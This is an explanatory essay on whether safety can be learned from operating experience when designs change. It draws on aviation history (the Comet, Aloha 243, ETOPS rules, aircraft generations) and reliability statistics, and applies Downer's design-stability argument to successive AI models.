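# Learning safety from operating experience, and whether it works when designs keep changing

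## How a safety record is built and what it can show

In January 2008, ice restricted the flow of fuel to both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 approaching London Heathrow, and the aircraft came down about 330 metres short of the runway. The ice had collected on a heat exchanger that warms the fuel and cools the oil. Rolls-Royce redesigned the part, and European regulators ordered airlines to fit the new version, the trade publication FlightGlobal reported.

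For decades, airlines, railways and nuclear operators have recorded failures, looked for the causes, and changed the equipment or the way people use it. In doing so they build up *operating experience*, which is knowledge of a system from its real use, including the hours or trips completed, the failures, the near misses and their causes. The method's weakness is that the next system may differ from the one that failed. Engineers have long asked how much that matters, and the question has become pressing for artificial intelligence, where developers keep replacing one trained model with another.

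Measuring how safe a system has been requires counting its failures over some amount of use. That amount is the *exposure*, measured in flights, reactor-years, miles or conversations, depending on the system. The *accident rate* is the number of accidents divided by the exposure. The choice of unit can greatly affect how safe a system looks. If two fleets have the same accident rate per hour, but one makes ten-hour flights and the other makes one-hour flights, the first has ten times as many accidents per flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that dangerous failures of flight-control electronics are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may suit these systems better than a rate per hour. For an emergency shutdown system, which sits idle until something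 else goes wrong, they suggest the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the system fails when it has to act.

In an industry with few accidents, accidents alone provide little data, so investigators also collect *precursors*, events that could have become accidents but did not. According to FlightGlobal's report, ice may have overwhelmed the 777's heat exchanger on other flights too. Any such flight that landed safely would be a precursor.

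### Predicting safety and improving it

People use operating experience both to predict how safe a system will be and to make it safer. Much of the disagreement about what an old record is worth comes from confusing these two uses.

Predicting failures from past experience requires a count of failures, a measure of exposure, and some assurance that the future will resemble the past. John Downer, who studies technology and its regulation at the University of Bristol, uses infantry rifles as a simple example in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). An army that knows how often its rifles have failed can expect the next ones to fail about as often, without knowing why they jam, as long as their manufacture and use stay the same. The prediction can still be wrong when the rifle itself hasn't changed. In Vietnam, humid conditions and changing discipline among the troops undermined much of the American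 infantry's reliability data.

Improvement also requires someone to find the cause and correct it. Investigators worked out, with the help of laboratory tests, that ice had built up inside the fuel system, broken loose (probably when the engines needed more fuel) and settled on the face of the heat exchanger. They could not have learned this by counting Boeing 777 crashes. The fuel was at −22°C when the thrust fell, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 777-236ER*.

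How widely a correction applies depends on how generally people frame it. Rolls-Royce's new heat exchanger fixed a problem in one engine, the Trent 800. In a 2009 directive, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then required modified heat exchangers on Airbus A330s and A340s with related Rolls-Royce engines, because those aircraft had similar fuel systems. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB 2010) went further and recommended that American and European regulators review their certification requirements, so that aircraft fuel systems in general would tolerate a sudden release of ice. The Independent's *Ice 'probable cause' of Heathrow crash-landing* noted that the investigators had found no published guidelines or tests for a fuel system's susceptibility to ice. A requirement to withstand ice would still be useful for engin designs that the new part doesn't fit, as long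 as aircraft carry fuel cold enough for the water in it to freeze.

### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a system has come through *n* trials without a failure. The trials were independent, and each carried the same unknown chance of failure, *p*. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, look for the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, derives the answer in two lines:

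$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

$$\ln(1-p) \approx -p \ \text{ for small } p, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 3/n$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback cite papers from 1981 and 1983 for the rule and describe it as very accurate when *n* is large. It is tolerable even when *n* is small. For ten clean trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, and the exact figure is 26%.

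The bound is looser than most people would guess. After a thousand flights without a crash, the true rate could still be three crashes per thousand flights, and no airline could stay in business at that rate. The bound also holds only if *p* is the same in every trial. If the manufacturer changes the design halfway through, *p* may change too, and the earlier trials count towards *n* only if there is separate reason to think that both versions fail equally often.

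Civil aviation's safety target is far beyond what such tests can show. For a new airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects each safety-critical system to suffer no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Downer notes that a single unit would need over 114,000 years to run for a billion hours. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take three billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

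Running many units side by side shortens the wait, but not by enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation in which a system that just met the target would have about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies about 100 million hours of flying for the whole fleet. Thirty such fleets would have to complete their working lives without one such failure before the rule of three gave the required bound. The target is defensible, since an aircraft has many critical systems and their risks add up, but nobody can check that a system meets it before the aircraft enters service.

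Other statistical methods do not remove this limit. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian approach, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no knowledge, the chance that a system which has run without failure for a time *t*₀ will do so for a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). When *t* equals *t*₀, that chance is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours, and who has no other evidence, must first see a billion hours without failure. A strong prior belief would reduce the hours needed, but the observer needs some other basis for it. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours from a thousand-hour test has to more or less believe in the million hours before the test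 begins.

Finding and fixing faults during testing makes a program more reliable, but progress slows as testing continues. In failure data from the testing of a command and control program, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from about 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to about 1,054 after the 130th. Nearly twelve times as much testing had lengthened the interval less than fourfold. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and the rest can cause failures very rarely. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

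A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. They argue that the only way to be confident a fix has done no harm seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. The two uses of experience therefore conflict somewhat, because correcting a system changes it, and the failure count then belongs, strictly speaking, to the version before the fix.

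Littlewood and Strigini also use statistics to ask whether a good record with earlier products could fill the gap. Suppose a manufacturer has used the same development method for *n* products, that all of them met their safety requirement, and that nobody had a prior view of the method's success rate. The expected chance that the next product will meet its requirement is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten successes out of ten leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh product will not. They think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the earlier ones. They knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products, and they ask whether, and how closely, building an automatic landing system resembles building a computer-mediated flight-control system.

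Testing tools have improved since the paper was published in 1993, but they cannot make up for the shortage of evidence it describes, because that evidence has to come from hours of actual use.

### Downer's argument about airliners

Downer starts from the same difficulty. He sets out the argument in *The Aviation Paradox* and at book length in *Rational Accidents* (2024).

Downer's paper starts from the premise that tests and models cannot establish a reliability of one failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to test, so engineers combine shorter tests with redundancy, the use of spare components. If two components each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing over some period, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. But failures can be linked. Birds fly in flocks, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike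 on the other more likely, and an exploding engine can damage the rest of the aircraft. The Heathrow accident is an example from outside the paper. The 777 had two engines so that it could survive the loss of one, but ice starved both of fuel on the same approach.

Tests also have what Downer calls the problem of relevance. A test is informative only to the extent that it resembles real use in the ways that matter, and no one can list all of those ways in advance. To check that an engine can swallow a bird, regulators fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, since thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about the species, the number and the speed. These details matter little for most engineering purposes, but a claim of one failure in a billion hours is a claim to near-certainty, and small mismatches between the test and real use are enough to defeat it. In *What Boeing’s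 Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer describes a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability, such as from 99.99% to 99.999%, obliges engineers to anticipate circumstances ten times rarer than before.

Airliners perform about as well as the calculations predict. They fly so many hours in total that service data can test the predictions afterwards. Downer cites a 1998 estimate that a traveller taking one random flight a day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, or about one chance in ten million per flight. This figure covers crashes from every cause, so it does not directly measure whether any single system meets its billion-hour target. But equipment failure causes few crashes, so it would be hard to argue that the predictions have been badly wrong.

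Airliners may not be alone in this. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States. These complex, software-driven machines reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year before a large outage in January 1990, which shows how suddenly a good record can end.

Downer resolves the paradox by denying that aviation really relies on tests and models in the way its paperwork implies. He says regulators look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old. In his account three practices make this work:

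- *Service experience* supplies the failures. Mistakes that escape the tests tend to surface only in rare circumstances, and it takes an enormous number of flights to meet them.
- *Recursive practice*, a term Downer takes from the historian Edward Constant, means investigating those failures and feeding the findings back into the design. Boeing compiles lessons from service in a volume called "Design Objectives and Criteria", which its engineers consult when they plan a new airliner. The habit extends to minor trouble: according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), designers also study delays, cancellations and heavy maintenance work on previous models.
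- *Design stability* is Downer's own term, and it means keeping new designs close to old ones so that the old record still applies. Airlines wanted the fuel savings from computerised flight controls and composite materials, yet manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used both for decades.

He says the practices depend on one another. Without exposure there is nothing to investigate, and without stability the findings go out of date, because most of them concern very specific details. He also says that a regulator who only wants to predict how safe an aircraft will be can rely on a good count of failures in a similar predecessor, but that making the next aircraft safer than the last requires recursive practice.

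If the industry has learned the reliability of one family of designs but not a general method for building reliable machines, then anyone with a fundamentally different design "would have to start almost from the beginning." Downer applies this to Concorde and, above all, to nuclear reactors. He thinks reactor safety assessments rely on a confidence that is justified only in aviation.

The argument against relying on tests alone is very strong, and Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by arithmetic. The claim about stability is harder to assess because it is unclear how different a design must be to count as fundamentally different. Downer himself says that regulators could never perfectly define a "light modification". He also cites Slayton and Spinardi's finding that many aviation engineers regard the move to composite materials as a radical innovation, but he replies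 that this only shows how conservative the engineers are. He may be right, but his theory is difficult to test if reports of radical change are treated as further evidence of stability.

Downer's own examples also suggest a weaker version of his thesis. Computerised controls and composites had built up a record on military aircraft before airliners used them, although military aircraft differ from airliners in shape, purpose and the risks their operators accept. Some experience evidently carried over between very different designs, one technology at a time. Downer's wording allows for this, since he says that *many* lessons become irrelevant when designs change and that a newcomer starts *almost* from the beginning. To find out how much experience carries over, we have to look at what happened when designs changed.

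### The argument about AI

Downer's paper deals with aircraft and reactors. Applied to AI, its reasoning is that learning safety from experience requires stable designs, and AI models are not stable because each newly trained generation behaves differently from the last. Experience with earlier models would therefore lose its value, and AI could not become safe in the way that flying did.

If a model holds a million conversations without a serious failure, that record puts an upper bound of about three in a million on its failure rate with the users it had at the time. The record puts no bound on the failure rate of the model's successor unless someone can show that the two are alike in the relevant respects. Littlewood and Strigini could find no accepted way to show this even for ordinary software.

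The point about improvement is less certain. A finding stays useful as long as the cause it identifies is still present, and that cause may lie outside the model itself, in the training methods, the permissions it receives, the computers it runs on or the people who monitor it. Some of these may stay the same from one generation to the next even when the model's behaviour changes. Whether they do, and how much the behaviour changes, are empirical questions.

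Nine bodies of experience bear on the argument, each at a particular point.

| Case | Premise or conclusion at issue | What the case can test |
|---|---|---|
| Jet airliners since 1958 | Safety learning needs stable designs | Whether safety improved across generations of aircraft, and how alike those generations were |
| ETOPS (the rules for flying twin-engined airliners far from any airport), Concorde and the 737 MAX | Earlier experience loses its value when designs change | What happened when new aircraft relied on an old record |
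| Nuclear reactors | Safety learning needs stable designs | Whether an industry with few plants and many designs can learn from its failures |
| Railways | Safety learning needs stable designs | What accident inquiries achieve where equipment changes slowly |
| Replacement of proven safety software | Earlier experience loses its value when designs change | How much evidence from an old version can count towards a new one |
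| Driverless cars | Safety learning needs stable designs | Whether a record can build up while the software keeps changing |
| Successive language models | AI generations are not stable | Which behaviours change between models and which persist |
| The AI agent break-ins of 2026 | Earlier experience loses its value when designs change | Whether the causes found lie in one model or in things that later models share |
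| Step-by-step release of AI systems | AI cannot become safe in the way that flying did | Whether developers can learn from one release in time to make the next one safer |

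## Jet airliners since 1958

A passenger boarding an airliner between 1968 and 1977 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on the flight. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tracked that risk through 2022, and MIT News' *Study* gives the whole series.

| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
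| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. Over the same period, airlines replaced almost all their aircraft. According to the 2026 edition of Airbus' yearly survey, *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958*, practically all jet flights in 2025 used designs from generations introduced since 1980. The decline shown in this table would be hard to explain if a safety record lost its value whenever the aircraft changed.

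Barnett prefers deaths per boarding to deaths per mile or accidents per flying hour because passengers want to know their chance of dying on a flight. He and Reig Torra took their figures from the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), and from the World Bank and the Flight Safety Foundation. They count deliberate attacks as well as accidents, so the series measures the safety of air travel as a whole rather than of the aircraft alone.

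They separately estimated that Covid-19 infections caught on aircraft led to around 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, including many people who never flew but caught the virus from someone who had. It makes sense to leave these deaths out of a study of crashes, but the number is large compared with accident deaths, which averaged about 137 passengers a year in the five years to 2024, according to Cirium's *Flying safer than ever*.

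Risk also varies widely between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by their safety records. The risk for 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million boardings in both the first group, which includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, and the second, which includes Brazil, India and Turkey. In the rest of the world it was 36.5 times as high as in the first group, or roughly 1 in 2.2 million, a little worse than the world average for 1998–2007. Sorting countries by their records guarantees some gap, but hardly one this large.

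At these levels a single crash can dominate the figures. Of the 153 passengers who died in the two safer groups, 123 were on one China Eastern flight in 2022. IATA (2025) reported that the fatality risk in North America had been zero since 2020. In January 2025 a regional jet collided with a military helicopter in the United States, killing 67 people.

### The Comet: from wreckage to rule

Engineers learned much of what they know about fatigue in pressurised cabins from the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet. Fatigue is the cracking of metal under repeated loads, each of which would be harmless on its own. Every flight puts such a load on the cabin, which is pressurised for the climb and depressurised for the landing.

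After the war, De Havilland chose to build the Comet rather than another version of a conventional airliner. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as its contemporaries, and the difference in pressure across its cabin wall was about 50% greater than usual. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes a company that knew it was going beyond past experience and tried to make up for it by testing. British rules called for a cabin designed to take twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin to take two and a half times its working pressure and tested it to twice. Its engineers and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements, believed that a cabin that survived double pressure would not fail from fatigue in service.

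By 1953 specialists had begun to doubt this, so the company repeatedly pressurised a test section of the cabin. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles. The company expected each Comet to make about 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

On 10 January 1954 Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba after only 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard. The British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) stopped its Comet services and set up a committee, which judged fire the most likely cause. Engineers modified the fleet to cover what the Registration Board's chairman called "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The committee's only recommendation about fatigue concerned the wing, because de Havilland's designers thought the 18,000 cycles had ruled out fatigue in the cabin. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet,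 G-ALYY, crashed near Naples after 900 flights. BOAC grounded the aircraft again, and this time the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough then put a third Comet into a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. It used water because a cabin filled with compressed air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb. The aircraft had already flown 1,230 times, and after the equivalent of another 1,830 flights the cabin split at a corner of the forward escape hatch. Strain gauge measurements showed that the stress at the edge of such a corner was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch, in an alloy that broke at about 65,000. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin, and the crack began at the edge, where the stress was higher.

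Meanwhile, the Royal Navy was searching the seabed off Elba with underwater television, and had recovered about 70% of the aircraft by the end of August. An Italian fishing boat brought up the most important piece, a section of the cabin roof from where the break had started.

The court found that the Comet lost near Elba had failed first in the roof, beside a small window for a direction-finding aerial, probably at the edge of a bolt hole. Too little of the Naples aircraft was recovered to tell where it broke. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) repeats a version of the popular account, in which the Comet crashed because its passenger windows were square. That account has the wrong opening but the right mechanism, because the court blamed high stress around the corners of "windows and other cut-outs". It also leaves out the test, which was a more instructive mistake.

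De Havilland had run its 18,000 cycles on a section of cabin that it had already pressurised about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure. The FAA later explained that these overloads had stretched the metal at the window corners and left it more resistant to fatigue than the same metal in any Comet that carried passengers (quoted in *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, a post by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). The earlier strength testing had therefore made the fatigue test unreliable. The court's technical advisers also pointed out that the section was only part of a cabin, and that the stiff bulkhead closing it off near the windows in question would have changed the stresses around them.

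A British rule of July 1956 addressed both problems by requiring manufacturers to fatigue-test a complete pressure cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. De Havilland also published what it had learned, and manufacturers turned to *fail-safe* design, in which the surrounding structure carries the load when one part cracks.

When a type stays in service, regulators usually impose a correction through an airworthiness directive, a binding order to everyone who operates the type, as European regulators did after the Heathrow accident. The Comet never returned to airline service in Britain in its original form, and the correction went into its successor, the Comet 4. The 77 aircraft of that series flew 1.7 million hours in all, whereas BOAC's earlier Comets had flown less than 25,000 hours when they were grounded.

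Downer could fairly cite the Comet as evidence for design stability. De Havilland went well beyond existing experience, tested more than anyone required, and still missed the fault. The fleet lost three aircraft to break-ups in the air in fewer than 9,000 flights, assuming flights averaged just under three hours, as G-ALYP's did. An Indian court attributed the first loss, near Calcutta in 1953, to a storm. But the rule drawn from these accidents was about how to test a pressure cabin, so it applied to aircraft that had little else in common with the Comet.

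### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Boeing designed the 737 to be fail-safe. Its designers divided the skin into panels about ten inches square, with straps between them to divert a spreading crack, so that a rupture would open one panel like a flap and release the pressure gently. The structure could also tolerate a crack 40 inches long.

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane.

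Downer reconstructs the failure from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report. Flaws in the glued joints between the skin panels had let in salt water. Corrosion forced the panels apart, which put more load on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around the rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but expected them to grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. In this case, the cracks lay in a row and suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

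Boeing had tested for both fatigue and rupture. It drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended. It also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it was designing for, and found no major cracks. But that fuselage was new, properly glued and indoors. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent nineteen years making short flights in warm, salty air. Boeing later tested an old fuselage, but its joints were sound and it had not flown in Hawaii. Engineers had learned from the Comet not to test a cabin whose metal they had already strained, and the Aloha accident showed that tests on a cabin in good condition could also reveal little about one that had spent years flying near the sea.

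Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", meaning one caused by a well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be false. He argues that such accidents are unavoidable because nobody can test every belief a design rests on. That is probably true in general, but the Aloha accident is a debatable example. By his own account, the industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that led to cracking. The Safety Board also criticised the airline's maintenance, though Aloha objected that it had met the FAA's requirements. Engineers had misjudged how quickly small cracks could link up, which is a narrower surprise than the word "unavoidable" suggests.

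Afterwards, maintenance moved further towards *damage tolerance*, which means assuming that cracks are present, working out how fast they could grow, and inspecting before they become dangerous.

The accident suggests that keeping a design the same is not enough to keep aircraft safe. The 737 was a very familiar airliner, but individual aircraft corrode and crack even if their design never changes. The oldest and most heavily used aircraft reach each new stage of wear first, so millions of flights by younger aircraft are poor evidence of what will happen to the older ones.

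### Collecting near misses

Near misses can reveal hazards before anyone dies in an accident. In December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood how low they were cleared to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

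In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes. NASA runs the system for the FAA because people are reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that can take away their licence. NASA staff remove names before circulating any reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

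Confidential reports can explain why someone made a mistake, which no instrument records, but they cannot give a rate, because a rise in reports may mean more problems or just more willingness to report them. Flight-data monitoring covers some of what the reports miss. Airlines download data from routine flights and use software to find events such as hard landings or approaches flown too fast, including those the crew did not notice or chose not to report. Because the airline also knows how many flights it made, it can calculate how often each event happens.

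The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together the US government, airlines, manufacturers and unions, chooses which safety problems to fix. It began in the late 1990s by studying past accidents and ranking possible remedies by how much risk each would remove, and later drew more on reports and flight data. It aimed to cut the risk of death in US commercial aviation by 80% in ten years. The FAA says the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, much faster than the worldwide rate, which has tended to halve each decade. The FAA credits the team's work together with new aircraft, new regulations and other activities, so 83% is an upper limit on what the team achieved. Nobody has isolated the part that came from learning from near misses.

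### Four generations of aircraft

Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations and calculates a ten-year moving average of fatal accidents for each. In the table below, the rates for the first two generations come from the last years in which they made more than a million flights.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
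| 1 | 1952 | Early automatic flight systems, dials in the cockpit | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 (about 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | Boeing 727, first 737s and 747s | 1.11 (about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight-management computers, terrain warnings | Boeing 757 and 767, later 737s | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 and 787 | 0.04 (2025) |

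These generations differ less than the term suggests. Airbus defines them by their cockpits and control systems, and the Boeing 737, the Boeing 747 and the Airbus A300 each appear in two of them. A manufacturer could move up a generation and keep much of what it knew about the fuselage, which is close to what Downer means by stability. Fly-by-wire was a bigger change, since computers now relayed the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and none of the fourth-generation models is a new version of an older one. The safety record still improved. It seems that an industry can replace a critical system without having to learn safety from scratch, at least when military aircraft have tried the system first and most other things stay the same.

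It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the technology, because rates from 1981 and 2008 also reflect the airports, air traffic control and training of those years. Only the third and fourth generations can be compared over the same decade, and the newer generation's fatal accident rate is less than a third of the older one's.

The difference is largest for loss of control in flight, the biggest cause of fatal accidents over the past 20 years. Fly-by-wire computers can stop a pilot from pitching or banking an aircraft beyond its limits. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, with data to 2023, put the fourth generation's rate of such accidents 90% below the third's, and the 2026 edition puts it 91% below. Both percentages seem to compare averages over each generation's whole history, which exaggerates the newer aircraft's advantage, because a larger share of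 the older generation's flying was done when all flying was more dangerous.

The last ten years make a fairer comparison. Third-generation jets had 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights in that period, and fourth-generation jets, which have fly-by-wire, had none. At the third generation's rate, the 21 million flights that fourth-generation jets made in 2025 would have produced about one such accident, so ten years without one is unlikely to be luck. But fourth-generation jets did have loss-of-control accidents earlier, when they already had fly-by-wire, so something else must have improved too, whether training, maintenance or the software.

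Accidents in which the crew mistakenly flies a controlled aircraft into the ground suggest the same thing. Airbus reports that the fatal rate for these accidents fell by 94% in 20 years, while the share of flights with modern navigation computers and terrain warnings rose from 68% to 99%. It also reports that the rate was 87% lower in the third generation, which introduced this equipment, than in the second. If the equipment alone cut the risk by 87%, its spread would have lowered the overall rate by about two thirds. The actual rate fell to less than a fifth of that level. This calculation is crude, since it mixes ten-year averages with single-year shares and the equipment itself improved, but the gap is large enough that procedures and training could have contributed substantially.

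Differences between countries may be the best evidence that safety depends on more than aircraft design. Manufacturers sell the same models all over the world, yet Barnett and Reig Torra's 36.5-fold gap between groups of countries is much larger than the gap between the two newest generations of aircraft. The measures differ, and some of the more dangerous countries also fly older aircraft, but design is unlikely to explain most of a difference that large. Airbus, too, credits regulation, training and safety culture.

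Airbus has a commercial interest in the finding that the fourth generation is safest, because its own aircraft made 79% of that generation's flights in 2025. The scheme puts Boeing's 737 MAX in the third generation, so its two crashes count against older technology. That placement follows from the definition of the generations. The two crashes do not account for the gap between the generations, because the third generation had about two fatal accidents a year over the decade.

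The 2025 figures also leave out the worst accident of the year. A Boeing 787, a fourth-generation aircraft, crashed in June after losing engine thrust, and 260 people died. Investigators had not established the cause when Airbus published the figures in February 2026, so Airbus did not classify or count the crash. Including it would raise the number of fatal accidents that year from three to four, and the number of deaths from 83 to 343. It would change the ten-year averages much less, adding under 0.01 per million flights to the fourth generation's rate.

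Accident figures also depend on which flights are counted. Airbus counts only jets with more than 40 passenger seats, nearly all of them Western-built, and records four fatal accidents in 33.6 million flights for 2024. IATA's wider count, summarised in EASA's *IATA Annual Safety Report 2024*, includes seven in 40.6 million.

The Airbus survey lacks the most helpful comparison, between a type's accident rate in its first few years and its rate later on. If airlines and manufacturers learn from operating a type, the early rate should be higher. Airbus starts each generation's curve in its tenth year, so the first point averages a decade, which hides any bad start. The fourth generation's first point, for example, includes the A320 crashes at Bangalore in 1990 and near Strasbourg in 1992, when few A320s were flying. The first Comets had a terrible start and the Comet 4 did much better, but that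 is one family of aircraft from the 1950s.

Better data would not entirely solve the problem, because a new aircraft type has made so few flights. Even after 100,000 flights without a fatal accident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30 fatal accidents per million flights, about 750 times the current average for fourth-generation jets.

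## New aircraft that relied on an old record: ETOPS, Concorde and the 737 MAX

A new airliner has almost no operating record, so regulators have to decide how far the record of earlier aircraft applies to it. For twin-engined aircraft flying far from any airport, the ETOPS rules set numerical criteria for that decision. ETOPS first stood for extended twin-engine operations, but the rules now also cover some long flights by other airliners.

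If an engine fails over an ocean, a twin-engined aircraft has to reach an airport on the remaining one. From 1953, American rules kept twins within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the aircraft's speed on one engine in still air. Three-engined aircraft had the same limit until 1964, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). As jet engines improved, airlines pressed for longer limits. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, then 120 minutes in 1985, so that twins could fly between the United States and Europe, and 180 minutes in 1988. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned two decades of guidance into binding rules, gives this history.

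### How engine hours earned distance

The FAA approves a particular combination of airframe and engine. Under the original method, aircraft with that combination first had to accumulate about 250,000 engine-hours in ordinary service, which is about 125,000 flying hours for a twin because each engine counts separately. The FAA then looks at how often crews have had to shut down an engine in flight, averaged over the previous 12 months across all such aircraft worldwide. The FAA's certification standard, *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, sets the limits below. The last column is calculated from these limits, assuming that one engine's failure does not make the other more likely to fail.

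| Permitted diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing the second engine during the longest diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 (for 240 minutes) |

The shutdown limit tightens faster than the permitted distance grows, so the risk in the last column falls as routes get longer. On an eight-hour flight with engines at the 180-minute limit, the chance of a first shutdown is about 1 in 3,000. Multiplying that by the 1 in 17,000 chance of a second shutdown gives a chance of about 1 in 50 million of losing both engines on the same flight.

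No airline could check the 1-in-50-million figure by counting crashes, but it can count engine shutdowns. A fleet whose engines just meet the 180-minute limit should have about five shutdowns in 250,000 hours. Five shutdowns give only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could be anywhere from a third of the limit to more than twice it.

The FAA therefore looks at the causes of engine shutdowns as well as their number. The manufacturer has to list every shutdown and every time an engine kept running but did not give the thrust the crew wanted. It must find a correction for each cause, unless nobody can identify the cause, no correction is feasible, or the fleet already meets the final limit. Airlines flying the long routes then have to adopt those corrections. When the FAA was writing the 2007 rule, Boeing and General Electric (GE) proposed wording that would have let a manufacturer stop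 looking for corrections once those it had were predicted to bring the rate down to the limit. The FAA refused because it had found that extra corrections were needed to offset unforeseen problems.

Monitoring of engine shutdowns continues after approval, but the rate can be misleading for a small fleet. A fleet of 100 twins flying ten hours a day accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns without exceeding a limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet of ten exceeds it with one, and stays above it until that shutdown drops out of the 12-month average. Airlines worried that they would lose their approval through bad luck. The FAA promised not to revoke an approval solely because of a high rate, and to look for a common cause first.

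Airlines also originally needed a year's experience with the exact combination of aircraft and engine before flying 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before moving up to 180 minutes. The FAA gradually accepted that some experience carries over, and let airlines substitute other evidence, such as extensive experience with a related engine on another aircraft. By 2008, according to the FAA, most new approvals had come through this accelerated process.

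The multiplication behind the 1-in-50-million figure is wrong when one cause stops both engines. In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 leaked fuel over the Atlantic, and its crew did not understand what was happening. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided to a landing in the Azores. The FAA responded by requiring a warning while there is still enough fuel to divert. The warning covers fuel shortages from any cause, including loading too little before take-off, so new aircraft can use it whatever engines they have.

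### The Boeing 777 in 1995

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 across oceans from its first day in service, before the fleet had any service hours. The FAA approved the Pratt & Whitney version for 180-minute ETOPS on 30 May 1995, and United Airlines began flying it between London and Washington on 7 June.

The 777 test programme was large by the standards of aircraft testing. Flight International, a trade magazine, reported more than 1,950 flights and 3,670 flight hours by the end of May. The programme included 1,000 simulated airline flights, 90 of them operated with United's ground and flight staff. Eight times, the crew flew for three hours on one engine.

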